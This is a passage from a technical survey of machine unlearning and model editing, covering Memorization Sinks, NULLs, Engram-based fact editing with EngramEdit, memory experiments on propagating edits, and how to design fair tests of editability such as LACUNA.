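Nobody knows how well GRAM's separation lasts through the instruction tuning and reinforcement learning that turn a model into a chatbot. Training with the modules on could make the core depend on them, and training with them off could change the core so much that the modules no longer work with it. GRAFT doesn't settle this, because it adds adapters to an ordinary frozen model during this later stage. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any production model and says it may never do so.

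## Giving each training source its own neurons

GRAM needs a separate module for every topic, which works for a few broad topics. But many deletion requests are much narrower, such as when a newspaper withdraws one article or a customer asks a company to delete a single record. A model trained on millions of documents can't have a module for each, so two related methods give each document its own combination of neurons from a shared pool. Memorization Sinks uses the pool to collect text that a model would otherwise memorise throughout its weights. NULLs (Natively Unlearnable LLMs) extends this so that a developer can switch off one source at a time.

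### Memorization Sinks

Language models tend to memorise passages that appear many times in their training data, which can violate privacy or copyright. *Memorization Sinks* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2025) first examined why such memorisation is hard to undo. The researchers trained a model with 344 million weights on 20,000 children's stories, plus 100 stories repeated 128 times each. They looked for the neurons responsible for the repeated stories and switched them off. This damaged the model's general ability more than the same procedure did when the repeated text was random tokens.

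A story consists of ordinary language, so a network can memorise it by adjusting features that it already uses for other text. Ghosal and colleagues prove that, in a simplified linear network, gradient descent is biased towards doing this because it finds the solution with the smallest weights. Storing a change of size Δ along one new direction adds Δ² to the squared size of the weights, whereas spreading it equally over n existing directions adds only about n(Δ/n)² = Δ²/n, provided those directions were initially weak.

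They next tried a strict form of gradient routing, in which the repeated stories updated only some neurons and all other stories updated only the rest. The model learned less well than an ordinary one, because most of its neurons learned nothing from the repeated stories. Removing the neurons reserved for those stories also did more harm the longer the model trained, because the other neurons had come to depend on them. A later method, Selective Gradient Masking, guards against this dependence.

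Memorization Sinks doesn't block any gradients. It controls which neurons run:

1. In each feed-forward layer, keep 70% of the neurons active for all text. The other 30% are the *sinks*.
2. Give every training document an ID, and use it to pick a fixed 30% of the sinks.
3. Whenever that document appears, run the shared neurons and the document's own sinks, with all other sinks set to zero. Update everything that runs.
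4. After training, switch off all the sinks.

### Why memorised text collects in the sinks

This procedure doesn't prevent the shared neurons from memorising a story. The separation arises because they forget the story more than its sinks do. A training step on a repeated story raises the score of the correct next token, and steps on other text tend to lower it again. All of those other steps update the shared neurons, but a story's sinks are active, and so updated, in only a fraction p of them.

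Ghosal and colleagues derive bounds on this effect for a single layer. If the small differences between the constants in the bounds are ignored, N training steps, k of them on the story, contribute roughly this much to the score of the correct token:

shared neurons: γ[k(1 − c) − (N − k)εc]

the story's sinks: γ[k(1 − c) − p(N − k)εc]

Here γ is the learning rate, c is the probability the network typically gives this token, and ε measures how similar the story's activations are to those of other text. With invented values of N = 10,000, k = 100, c = 0.01, ε = 0.5 and p = 0.3, the shared neurons end up at about 50γ and the sinks at 84γ.

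A second effect, similar to absorption in gradient routing, strengthens the separation. Once the sinks predict the story well, training on it does little to make the shared neurons relearn it, while training on other text keeps overwriting what they had memorised. The bounds don't capture this effect because they are informative only while the network's predictions of the story are still uncertain.

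The measurements fit this account. When the same story appeared every 40 steps, an ordinary model kept learning and forgetting it, while a model with sinks had a lower and steadier loss on it. In the main experiment, the shared neurons' loss on the repeated stories began to rise late in training, which suggests that these neurons had memorised some of the text early on and then forgotten it.

### How much the sinks removed

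In the main experiment, an ordinary model's loss on the 100 repeated stories fell almost to zero. With its sinks switched off, the new model's loss on them was about two-thirds that of a model that hadn't memorised them. It still predicted new stories about as well as the ordinary model, and better than a model trained without the repeated stories. The shared neurons had therefore learned general skills from the repeated stories but kept only part of their wording.

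Ghosal and colleagues then trained models with 360 million and 1.7 billion weights on web text and a small set of repeated stories. Switching off the sinks closed at least half of the gap between the loss on repeated stories and the loss on new ones, but much of the memorised text may remain in the shared neurons. The method also needs each document to keep the same ID. In the small model, it still worked when 10% of the IDs were wrong, but much less well when 50% were.

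These experiments always switched off all the sinks together, so they don't show whether a developer could remove one document and keep the rest.

### NULLs

*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) addresses that problem by assigning a set of sinks to each *source*, which can be a document, a publisher or a group of documents on one topic. The source's name seeds a pseudo-random number generator, which picks the same sinks every time. This selection is the source's *mask*, and the developer can regenerate it from the name instead of storing it.

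In the Wikipedia experiment, each layer had 500 shared neurons and a pool of 8,000 sinks, and each article used 100 of the sinks. A given sink has a 1 in 80 chance of belonging to any particular article, so in each layer two articles share 1.25 sinks on average, and about 28% of pairs share none. There are roughly 10²³² ways to choose 100 sinks from 8,000, so millions of articles can each have a different mask. Giving every article 100 neurons of its own would require 600 million neurons per layer.

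Each sink is still used for about 75,000 of the 6 million articles, so only the combination of sinks is specific to an article, not any single neuron. The low overlap also protects the sinks from forgetting. In the invented example above, lowering p from 0.3 to 1/80 raises the sinks' total from 84γ to 98γ.

Fully separate parts are practical with only a few sources. In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) let each data owner train a separate set of feed-forward layers alongside a frozen public model, then combine the layers into one model. They tested this with seven datasets and up to 37 billion weights. Removing an owner's layers removes everything the model learned from that owner's data, because no other weights were trained on it. NULLs can't guarantee this, since every source updates the shared neurons. But FlexOlmo needs more weights for each additional owner, and no owner's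 layers learn from another owner's data.

### Switching off one Wikipedia article

Ghosal and colleagues trained a NULLs model with 1 billion weights on about 6 million Wikipedia articles, going through the text seven times. GPT-5 turned factual sentences into fill-in-the-blank questions, each with a correct answer and several plausible wrong ones. They scored each fact by its *truth ratio*:

truth ratio = probability of the correct answer / average probability of the wrong answers

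with each probability adjusted for the length of the answer. A ratio above 1 counts as knowing the fact. They also trained a model without the target articles, and used it to sort the facts:

| Kind of fact | Definition | After switching the article off |
|---|---|---|
| Unique | Only one article states it, and the retrained model gets it wrong | Mostly lost |
| Inferred | Only one article states it, but the retrained model gets it right | Kept |
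| Shared | Several articles state it | Kept |

"Off" here means the model used the mask of the most similar other article, so it could still draw on related material. The NULLs model's average truth ratios were close to the retrained model's for all three kinds of fact. The definitions of unique and inferred facts partly determine the retrained model's results on them, but not the NULLs model's, so the match is good evidence that the method approximates retraining.

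Two gradient-based unlearning methods did much worse: gradient ascent and negative preference optimization (NPO), a related method designed to be more stable. As they trained the model on the target article, it lost facts from similar articles about as fast as facts from the article itself. Stopping earlier would have preserved more of the related facts, but also more of the article.

In further experiments on a quarter of Wikipedia, increasing the number of sinks from 50 to 250 per article, with the same proportion of overlap, raised the average truth ratio from about 1 to 5.8 when the article was on. It had no consistent effect when the article was off. When masks overlapped more, the model learned less about each article, and slightly more leaked into the shared neurons.

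The method seems to do little harm to general ability. On four benchmarks, the NULLs model averaged 56.0% and an ordinary model of the same size averaged 55.5%. But both models are weak. On Winogrande, a two-option test of common sense, they scored 53% and 51%, where guessing would get 50%. We therefore can't tell from this comparison whether NULLs would make a more capable model worse.

### The Harry Potter books

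In the second experiment, Ghosal and colleagues removed a larger source, the seven Harry Potter books. They first trained a model with 1 billion weights on the books and web text. They grouped the web text by meaning into 5,000 clusters and gave each cluster its own mask, with one more mask for the books. For comparison, they trained a model of the same size on the web text alone.

With the books' mask off, the NULLs model and the model that had never trained on the books had similar losses on the text of the books and similar truth ratios on 200 questions about them. Given the opening words of the first book, the NULLs model wrote about Hogwarts with the mask on and about a city council with it off. Ghosal and colleagues also searched for unusual prompts that would make the model reproduce the books. With the mask off, finding such prompts was about as hard as it was for the model that had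 never trained on them.

For the relearning test, the researchers fine-tuned the models on some of the text and measured the loss on other passages from the books. The NULLs model with the mask off learned at about the same rate as the comparison model, while an ordinary model that had unlearned the books through NPO recovered within 10 steps. The NULLs result is stronger evidence of removal than the failed prompts, because the neurons still in use gave the model no head start in relearning the books.

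### What switching off requires

The developer has to define the sources before training. If each source is a publisher, the model has no mask for a single article, and if each source is an article, it has no mask for a person who appears in thousands of them. Ghosal and colleagues call requests that don't match a predefined source an open problem. Switching off a source only removes facts, so a developer who wants to correct a fact needs another way to supply the new answer.

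Each run of the model also requires choosing a mask. The experiments supplied the correct one whenever an article was meant to be on. In practice, the model would compare the prompt with a summary vector for each source and use the mask for the closest match. A wrong match would hide facts stored in the model, and a question comparing two obscure painters would get the mask for only one of them.

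Permanent removal is harder than the experiments suggest. If a developer just stops using a mask, the information stays in the weights, and anyone who has them can regenerate the mask from the source's name and switch it back on. The relearning test doesn't cover this attack. A company can prevent it only by keeping the weights on its own servers instead of publishing them.

Ghosal and colleagues suggest setting a source's sinks to zero for permanent removal, but their experiments only switch masks. With the Wikipedia settings, each deletion would destroy 1/80 of the remaining pool of sinks on average. After 55 deletions, the other articles would have lost about half of their sinks, since (79/80)⁵⁵ ≈ 50%. This damage might be acceptable for a few deletions, but not for a service that receives deletion requests every day.

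### Removing a source and removing a concept

*Revisiting the Past* (2025) distinguishes *data-level* unlearning, which removes the influence of particular training examples, from *concept-level* unlearning, which removes knowledge of a subject. NULLs does data-level unlearning and preserves facts that several sources share. This is the right result if a publisher has withdrawn one article, but not if the developer wanted the model to forget the subject. The web text in the Harry Potter experiment almost certainly included reviews and fan pages, so switching off the neurons for the books would leave whatever the model had learned from those pages.

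Retraining without the source has the same limitation. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an image generator retrained without any copyrighted pictures of Spiderman. It might still draw the character, and its training data could still include photographs of people in Spiderman costumes. Deleting everything to do with comic books, spiders, red and blue would remove far more than intended.

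A model can sometimes reproduce a text word for word even after the text's source is removed. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, found passages that a model could complete word for word, deleted them from the training data, and trained a new model from scratch. The new model could still complete about 40% of the passages when they deleted only exact copies, and about 1% when they also deleted partial matches. The passages it could still complete included near-duplicates of text left in the training data and predictable patterns such as counting. Similarly, a NULLs model could still reproduce an article after its source is removed if another website has copied the article and the copy belongs to a different source.

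A model may learn a concept that no single source states. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), researchers fine-tuned a language model only on the distances between an unnamed city and other cities. The model could then identify the city as Paris and answer further questions about it. In a NULLs model, knowledge inferred from many sources would probably end up in the shared neurons, which no mask switches off.

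A developer can treat a whole topic as one source, which makes NULLs more like GRAM. How well removal works then depends on how completely the developer identified the relevant documents before training, and on how much information about the topic the remaining documents contain.

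## Storing facts in memory that can be rewritten

A developer can use NULLs to switch off everything a model learned from one source, but not to replace a wrong answer with a right one. Correcting an answer is easier if the model stores the underlying fact in an entry that an editor can find and overwrite. Several recent language models contain large tables of learned vectors, with entries for single tokens or short phrases. When one of these tokens or phrases appears in the text, the model looks up its vector and uses it in later computation. The text alone determines which entries the model looks up, so an editor can tell in advance which inputs will use a changed entry.

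Developers built these tables to add capacity with little extra computation or GPU memory, and did not have editing in mind. A model reads only a few entries per token, however large the table is, and can keep the rest in ordinary computer memory.

### One entry per token

In many current models, a feed-forward layer computes

y = W_d [ s(W_g x) ⊙ (W_u x) ]

Here x is the incoming activation, the three Ws are weight matrices, s is a simple nonlinear function, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Sadhukhan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *STEM*, replaced W_u x with a vector U[t] that the layer looks up for the current token t:

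y = W_d [ s(W_g x) ⊙ U[t] ]

The context still affects the result through s(W_g x), but U[t] is the same wherever the token appears. The new model had this change in a third of its feed-forward layers. It used 1.41 billion weights per token, against the ordinary model's 1.5 billion, so it needed slightly less computation. It averaged 56.6% on eight benchmarks, while the ordinary model averaged 55.8%. However, it needed much more storage, with 6.75 billion weights in total instead of 1.5 billion.

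Sadhukhan and colleagues left the prompt "The capital of Spain is" unchanged but gave the model the entries for "Germany" wherever it would have read those for "Spain". The most likely next word changed from "Madrid" to "Berlin". If two names have different numbers of tokens, an editor can repeat or leave out some of the new name's entries, or use their average. Replacing the entries for the United States with those for the Czech Republic this way produced a paragraph about Prague, and replacing them with those for California produced one about Sacramento.

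The examples are striking because the rest of the network still received the word "Spain", so the table entries must carry much of the information that the model uses to identify a country. But a few successful examples are weak evidence that the model is easy to edit. Sadhukhan and colleagues say the edits are highly reliable and change little else, but they give no success rate, no measure of side effects and no comparison with another editing method.

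The swap also changes much more than one fact, because it makes the model treat Spain as Germany. A permanent version would presumably change the model's answers about Spain's language and population too. To change only the capital, an editor would have to work out which part of the vector to modify.

Entries for single tokens also combine unrelated meanings. *MoME* (Li, Sigal and Liao, 2026) points out that the snake and the programming language have to share one vector for "python". It instead stores several vectors per token and uses the context to choose among them. This separates the meanings, but an editor can no longer tell from the text alone which vector the model will read.

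### Entries for short phrases

Engram, a memory module from the AI company DeepSeek and Peking University, uses phrases of two and three tokens. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, argue that ordinary models waste computation on fixed phrases. For example, a model can take about six layers to work out that "Diana, Princess of Wales" refers to one person. Engram looks such phrases up:

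1. Take the last two and the last three tokens of the text so far, ignoring differences such as capital letters.
2. Convert each phrase into row numbers with a *hash function*, a fixed rule that always gives the same phrase the same number. There are too many possible phrases for each to have its own row, so unrelated phrases sometimes share one. Engram uses eight hash functions for each phrase length, which makes it unlikely that two phrases share all their rows.
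3. Join the vectors from those rows into one vector, e.
4. Compare e with the current activations h, and scale its contribution by a *gate* between 0 and 1.

The gate is

α = σ( norm(h) · norm(W_K e) / √d )

where σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, norm rescales a vector to a standard size, and d is the length of h. The model then adds roughly α·W_V e to its activations. If a phrase doesn't fit the context, the gate can close and keep its vector out.

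Cheng and colleagues compared two models that each had 27 billion weights and used the same training data and the same amount of computation per token. One model had 5.7 billion of its weights in Engram tables. The Engram model scored 60.4% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 57.4% for the other model, and 55.9% against 50.9% on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks. On PopQA, which asks about people and things that are often obscure, the gain was only 0.2 points. The memory improved the model, but these scores don't show that it works mainly as a store of facts.

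Better evidence comes from *EngramEdit* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which found that switching the memory off badly damaged the model's factual recall but had much less effect on its ability to answer questions about a text in the prompt. The paper concludes that an editor might be able to update facts in the memory without changing the rest of the network.

### How EngramEdit changes an entry

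Cai and colleagues tested this on LongCat-Flash-Lite, a model with 68.5 billion weights, of which 31.4 billion are in phrase tables. It looks up the last two, three and four tokens, and averages the resulting vectors with the token's ordinary input vector before the first layer. There is no gate, so changes to several entries simply add up. An edit has four steps:

1. *Collect rewordings.* The model writes four rewordings of the request, varying the words just before the subject, because those words determine which phrases it looks up.
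2. *Find a target.* At the last token of the subject, add a temporary vector δ to the memory's output. Adjust only δ, by gradient descent, until the model gives the new answer for all five wordings. This closely follows the way locate-then-edit methods find v\*.
3. *List the phrases.* "The employer of Alex" uses the entries for "of Alex" and "employer of Alex", among others. "The company that employs Alex" uses "employs Alex" and "that employs Alex".
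4. *Spread the change over the entries.* Find the set of changes that comes closest to the targets without altering widely used entries too much.

The last step is a regularised least-squares problem. Let A_pj be 1 if wording p looks up phrase j, and 0 otherwise. Let u_j be the change to that phrase's entry, and δ_p the change that wording p needs. The editor minimises

Σ_p ‖Σ_j A_pj u_j − δ_p‖² + Σ_j λ_j ‖u_j‖²

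The first part measures how far the combined changes are from the targets. The second penalises large changes, with a higher penalty λ_j for shorter and more common phrases. If the rows of U and B contain the changes and the targets, and Λ is a diagonal matrix of the penalties, the exact solution is

U = (AᵀA + Λ)⁻¹AᵀB

Suppose one wording needs a change of 1 and looks up two phrases, a rare one with a penalty of 0.1 and a common one with a penalty of 1. The editor minimises

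(u_rare + u_common − 1)² + 0.1·u_rare² + u_common²

Setting both derivatives to zero gives

0.1·u_rare = u_common = 1 − u_rare − u_common

so u_rare = 1/1.2 ≈ 0.83 and u_common ≈ 0.08. Together they provide a change of about 0.92, slightly less than the target. An unrelated sentence that contains only the common phrase shifts by 0.08. If both penalties were 0.1, each entry would move by 0.48, and so would that sentence.

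The invented penalties are close to the real ones, which could range from 0.06 for a rare four-token phrase to 0.86 for the most common two-token phrases. Varying the penalties made little difference, though. When Cai and colleagues used a small uniform penalty instead, locality on CounterFact fell only from 85.2% to 84.7%.

Phrase length mattered much more. When the editor could change only four-token entries, locality rose to 87.4%, but success fell from 99.5% to 68.9%. When it could change single-token entries as well as phrases, locality fell to 74.6% with no gain in success. This suggests that permanent edits may work poorly in a memory like STEM's, which has only single-token entries.

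Solving for all the wordings together was also important. On ZsRE, a set of factual questions, success fell from 97.3% to 57.4% when the editor solved for each wording separately.

### Results after thousands of edits

Cai and colleagues made 2,000 edits in batches of 100. UnKE and MoEEdit, two of the comparison editors, change the weights of the network itself. "Memory fine-tuning" uses ordinary gradient descent to change the memory entries that the network looks up when it processes the subject of the original prompt.

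| | CounterFact: success | Generality | Locality | ZsRE: success | Generality | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 9.5% | 11.2% | 86.8% | 36.9% | 36.5% | 41.6% |
| UnKE | 84.5% | 58.0% | 47.5% | 86.9% | 79.0% | 49.9% |
| MoEEdit | 99.1% | 67.1% | 63.5% | 85.1% | 78.7% | 44.4% |
| Memory fine-tuning | 99.0% | 59.1% | 85.2% | 66.9% | 56.5% | 36.9% |
| EngramEdit | 99.5% | 97.0% | 85.2% | 97.3% | 93.7% | 38.3% |

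EngramEdit's biggest advantage is generality, and much of that advantage comes from the rewordings. When memory fine-tuning used the same rewordings on CounterFact, its generality rose from 59.1% to 90.7%. On ZsRE it reached only 64.2%, so the rest of EngramEdit's procedure makes a large difference on that dataset.

The fall in locality on ZsRE, from 41.6% to 38.3%, understates the damage. ZsRE measures locality as accuracy on unrelated questions, so newly correct answers can cancel out newly wrong ones. In a second run, Cai and colleagues counted the two separately. After 2,000 edits, 5.25% of the unrelated answers had gone from right to wrong and 0.92% from wrong to right. The model had been right on only about 42% before editing, so it lost about one in eight of its correct answers. MoEEdit turned only 2.30% of answers from right to wrong, and UnKE 2.95%. EngramEdit therefore did more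 damage than these weight editors on ZsRE, though far less on CounterFact.

Most of the damage on CounterFact comes from shared phrases. About 92% of new errors on unrelated prompts occurred when the prompt contained a phrase whose entry the editor had changed, usually for another fact. Half of the failures to generalize came from the roughly 2% of test rewordings that contained none of the phrases edited for their fact.

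Neither benchmark tests for side effects on other facts about the edited subject. If EngramEdit changes the stored fact about Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue, some of the edited entries may also be active when a user asks where Darrieux was born. Step 2 partly protects against this by penalizing changes to how the model completes "Danielle Darrieux is a".

After a longer sequence of 5,000 edits on CounterFact, only 49 had failed, and 48 of those were among the 433 facts that shared an edited phrase with another fact. The model kept over 96% of its average score on six general tasks, although its ability to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing fell more. AlphaEdit and MEMIT broke down within about 2,000 edits in earlier tests, but those tests used other models and made the edits one at a time, so the comparison is only rough.

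### Editability found after the fact

LongCat-Flash-Lite was not trained for editing, and EngramEdit appeared in October 2026, nine months after Engram. In terms of the co-design loss, the developers trained only for the task, and the structure they chose happens to suit a particular editor. Training such a model on rehearsed edits might improve locality further, for instance by teaching it to rely less on common phrases.

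It is also unclear how much the trained memory contributes. EngramEdit leaves the original tables untouched to avoid changing rows that unrelated phrases share. It stores each change in a separate table under the exact phrase, and the model adds the change whenever it looks that phrase up. This makes edits easy to undo. Switching off the changes for one fact, fewer than five entries on average, made 5,228 of 5,850 prompts that had succeeded fail, while switching off the same number of other changes made none fail.

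But a developer could also attach a table like this to an ordinary transformer, adding a vector to the input whenever a chosen phrase appears. Cai and colleagues ran every editor on the same model, LongCat-Flash-Lite, so their results show that EngramEdit edits that model well, but not that the model is easier to edit than one without phrase tables.

Newer models, such as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, use similar memory with a gate. Changing an entry also changes how far the gate opens, so the effects no longer simply add up. Cai and colleagues derived a version of the method for this case but did not test it.

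### Questions that need several facts

MQuAKE tests whether edits propagate by asking questions that combine two to four facts. In one case, the edits change the football coach Fernando Santos's citizenship from Portugal to the United Kingdom, and change the United Kingdom's head of state to Emmerson Mnangagwa. The model then has to name the head of state of the country where Santos is a citizen.

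After edits for 3,000 such cases, the model answered about 6% of them correctly when it had to reply at once, no better than after plain fine-tuning. When it could reason in writing first, it answered about 25% correctly, compared with 8.5% after fine-tuning, the next best method. Its accuracy fell from 37% on questions with two steps to 20% with three and 15% with four. The scoring is lenient because a case counts as correct if the model correctly answers any one of several versions of the question.

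Written reasoning probably helps because the memory responds only to words in the text. The question about Santos never mentions the United Kingdom, so nothing in it triggers the second edit. Once the model has written "United Kingdom", it can look up the edited entry. A model that works out the country without writing it down can't look up the entry, even if its memory holds the right answer.

### A controlled test of memory and propagation

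A memory that the model addresses with its activations could avoid this problem, because an intermediate conclusion could retrieve the next fact without appearing in the text. *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking* (Niu, 2026) tested a memory of this kind in small transformers trained on invented facts. The data consisted of 2,000 entities with 20 facts each, and questions that combine two facts. For example, answering where Mary's employer is based requires both "Mary works at Acme" and "Acme is in Springfield".

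The experiment varied two features separately, which gave four kinds of model. The first was a *loop*: half of the models ran the same three layers four times, while the other half had 12 different layers. The second was a shared memory of 128 small feed-forward networks called *experts*. At three points in the computation, a router used the current activations to pick two experts and added their combined output to the activations. All three points used the same memory, so a fact stored there was available at each of them.

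Niu edited the first of the two facts, for example by giving Mary a new employer. In models with memory, the edit changed one row of weights in the expert that the model used most for that fact, by adding a vector pointing from the old answer's output vector towards the new one's. In models without memory, the edit changed four columns of a feed-forward matrix in a similar way. Niu increased the strength of each edit until the model named the new employer, and then asked the two-step question. An edit counted as propagating only if the model gave the new employer's city.

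These are the propagation rates over five training runs of each model:

| | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| 12 different layers | 0–3% (mean 1%) | 71–96% (mean 81%) |
| Three layers, run four times | 4–30% (mean 13%) | 78–92% (mean 86%) |

Every run with memory did better than every run without it, while the loop made no detectable difference among models with memory. The ordinary 12-layer model never learned to combine facts in new ways, so it had probably memorised the answers to its two-step questions, as the models in *Behemoth* seem to have memorised where each person lives. The looped model without memory learned to combine facts, but edits to it rarely propagated. So a model can combine facts well without using an edited fact in its conclusions.

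Further tests on the looped model with memory suggest why its edits propagate. In every case Niu tested, the model used the same main expert for a fact whether the fact answered a question directly or was the second step in answering it. Suppressing that expert throughout the computation cut recall of the fact to 17% on average, while suppressing other experts had almost no effect. The model seems to read the first fact, put the result into its activations, and use that result to look up the second. If an edit changes the first result, the model looks up a different second fact.

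The rates include only edits that worked on the direct question. All edits did without memory, but in one run with memory about a third failed. Niu also searched much less thoroughly for the right place to edit in the looped model without memory, so a better editing method might narrow the gap.

### Leakage to facts stored in the same place

The memory doesn't have a separate slot for each fact. With about 40,000 facts and 128 experts, each expert holds roughly 312. Editing one row in the looped model changed between 6% and 30% of the other facts tested in the same expert, depending on the training run. Facts with similar activations were most at risk:

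| Similarity to the edited fact (cosine) | Share of facts that changed |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 5% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 21% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 50% |

Rewriting all 320 rows of the expert instead of one raised the damage to between 78% and 92% but did not make the edit more successful. A one-row edit did little damage elsewhere, changing about 1.5% of the answers on a fixed set of 50 unrelated facts, compared with none in the models without memory.

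Niu also trained looped models with only 13 experts, so each expert held about 3,000 facts. Edits still propagated 78% of the time, but they changed about 5% of unrelated facts. Dividing the memory among more experts therefore mainly reduces changes to unrelated facts.

### Limits of the synthetic task

Natural language is harder. Each invented fact in Niu's experiment has one fixed form, and Niu knows exactly which other facts depend on it. A model trained on natural language learns the same fact from many wordings and may store parts of it outside the memory. Even in this simple setting, the looped model recalled 33% of its facts with the memory switched off. Niu also tested only two-step questions and measured each edit on its own, so the experiment can't show whether leakage would build up over thousands of edits.

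A looped model with memory can learn ordinary text almost as well as a standard model of similar size. In a separate test on web pages, its perplexity (a measure of prediction error) was 21.7, compared with 21.2 for the standard model. But Niu made all the edits in models trained on invented facts.

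## Tests that would show a model is more editable

The claim behind co-design is that a change in training makes later edits better. Testing it requires at least two networks that differ only in their training. Both should receive the same edit requests from the same editor, with equal effort spent on each network. Many editing experiments, including those in EngramEdit, can't test the claim because they compare several editors on one network.

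### Two training methods and two editors

Suppose a developer prepares a network for a new editor and reports that 70% of edits succeed, compared with 50% for an older editor on a standard network. At least three situations could produce these numbers, as the invented scores below show.

| Source of the gain | Standard network, old editor | Standard network, new editor | Prepared network, old editor | Prepared network, new editor |
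|---|---|---|---|---|
| A better network | 50% | 50% | 70% | 70% |
| A better editor | 50% | 70% | 50% | 70% |
| Only the match between them | 50% | 50% | 50% | 70% |

The developer reported only the first and last columns of scores, which are the same in every row. The two middle columns distinguish the explanations. Subtracting the training gain with the old editor from the training gain with the new one gives the *interaction*:

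interaction = (prepared, new − standard, new) − (prepared, old − standard, old)

This is zero in the first two rows and 20 points in the third. A matched gain is still useful, but it disappears if the developer changes editors.

*Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (Liu, Bauer and Manning, 2025) tests a version of this design on BERT and reports that leaving out dropout helps MEND but makes no difference to ReFT. The gain with MEND was highly significant across five random seeds, though it appeared only after enough pretraining. This resembles the third row of the table. However, a significant gain with one editor and an insignificant gain with another don't prove that the two gains differ, which requires testing the interaction between dropout and editor. The paper's accuracy score also pools edited facts with unrelated ones, so it doesn't separate successful edits from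 side effects.

The second editor should work differently from the first. In the Edit-Ready Training benchmark, Ropinski and Kranz found that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 scored the networks similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.78. The scores of two weaker editors were almost uncorrelated with Opus's (0.02 and −0.14). Testing with Astra and Opus alone would have made the gains look more general than they are.

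### Equal effort

A step size that suits the standard network may be wrong for the prepared one, so the editor's settings should be tuned separately for each network, with the same tuning budget and with practice requests that aren't in the test.

Luck also affects the result, especially when the editor is a language model. *Keel* (2026), which uses such editors to repair a vision-language model, found that the same task can end with a useful edit or with none. It therefore runs several editors independently, scores their edits on 1,000 held-out questions, and keeps the most accurate edit that passes a test of improvement. That makes sense for deployment, but a fair comparison of two networks requires the same number of attempts on each, because the best of ten edits will tend to beat the best of two even on identical networks.

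The order of the edits can also bias the results. Ropinski and Kranz hid each network's training from the editors, but in most settings the editors worked on the standard networks one to three days after the prepared ones. A random order would rule out any effect of changes to the editors during that time.

### What to edit, and what to report

A network trained with edits that move sparrows to another class may become easier to edit only for sparrows. The test therefore needs to edit concepts that the network has learned but that weren't edited during training, as the Edit-Ready Training benchmark does. Methods such as GRAM are designed only to let a developer remove topics chosen in advance, so their tests should instead use documents and tasks on those topics that were held out of training.

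Accuracy before the edit matters because a less accurate network has less accuracy to lose. Suppose an edit lowers one network's accuracy on unrelated questions from 90% to 85%, and another's from 70% to 69%. The edit has fewer side effects on the second network, but the first is still far more accurate. The test should also use facts that both networks learned before the edit, because replacing "Seattle" with "Paris" as the Space Needle's location is a different task from teaching "Paris" to a network that never learned the location.

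The comparison should also account for training compute and extra labels. A standard network might also improve with the extra computation that rehearsal uses, and it should be trained on the same labels.

### Checking where an edit lands

Output scores can't show whether an edit reached the weights that store a fact, because in an ordinary network nobody knows which weights those are. Using a localisation method to find them would be circular, since the test would only measure agreement with that method. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, avoided this problem by choosing the weights before the model learned the facts. Their test, released in July 2026, works as follows:

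1. Take 1,200 invented people, with details such as email addresses and phone numbers, and divide them into six groups.
2. Assign each group its own random 5% of the weights, leaving out the input embeddings, the normalisation layers and the last two transformer blocks.
3. Continue pretraining an OLMo model with 1 or 7 billion weights. Text about a person updates only that group's weights, as in gradient routing, while ordinary text updates the whole model.
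4. Ask an unlearning method to remove details from three groups and keep those in the other three.
5. Give each weight a score for how much the method changed it, and compare the scores of planted and other weights.

The localisation score is the probability that a randomly chosen planted weight has a higher change score than a randomly chosen weight from elsewhere. Random changes score 0.5 and perfect targeting scores 1. There are several ways to measure change, and each method's score uses the one that gave it the best result.

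One of the four methods, OracleGrad, knows which weights hold the unwanted details and changes only those. It raises the loss on these details and lowers it on the ones to keep. SimNPO is a fine-tuning method that can change any weight, while MemFlex uses gradients to choose which parts to change. These are the results for email addresses in the smaller model:

| Method | Tokens still correct, details to remove | Tokens still correct, details to keep | Localisation score |
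|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 63.2% | 58.8% | 0.500 |
| MemFlex | 36.8% | 98.0% | 0.500 |
| SimNPO | 17.7% | 100% | 0.515 |
| OracleGrad | 1.6% | 100% | 0.915 |

SimNPO looks successful from its outputs but hardly targeted the planted weights. Localisation scores were almost the same for the other kinds of detail and for the larger model.

In a relearning test, Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned the models on other people's details and counted how many of 100 removed profiles leaked at least once in 200 attempts. For email addresses, AlphaEdit and MemFlex left many profiles recoverable, SimNPO left fewer, and OracleGrad left the fewest. Boglioni and colleagues conclude that precise targeting makes removal more robust.

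The evidence for that conclusion is mixed. SimNPO localised poorly but resisted relearning as well as OracleGrad did on phone and driver's licence numbers. The two methods also use different losses, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of knowing the location. Precision more clearly helps preserve general ability. On the larger model, SimNPO lowered scores on the knowledge test MMLU by 25 to 31 points, while OracleGrad changed them by less than 2.

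The scores of 0.5 are also partly a result of the design. The planted weights are scattered at random, while AlphaEdit makes low-rank changes to whole matrices, so it couldn't pick them out even if it found the right layer. Planting the details in whole neurons and attention heads would be a fairer test for such editors, and it worked about as well in early trials. The planted area can't be much smaller, because models given only 1% or 2% of the weights didn't memorise enough.

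LACUNA could become a test of co-design, because its model is a prepared network and OracleGrad is the matching editor. To measure how much the planting itself helps, one could run the same editors on a model trained without the masks, restricting OracleGrad's loss to a random 5% of weights.

### Steering at many strengths

With steering, the result also depends on the strength, so comparing methods at a single strength can favour whichever one works best there. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) instead traces how side effects grow as the wanted effect gets stronger. Its evaluation suite, SteerScope, which appeared in October 2026, covers 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on two sizes of Gemma 2.

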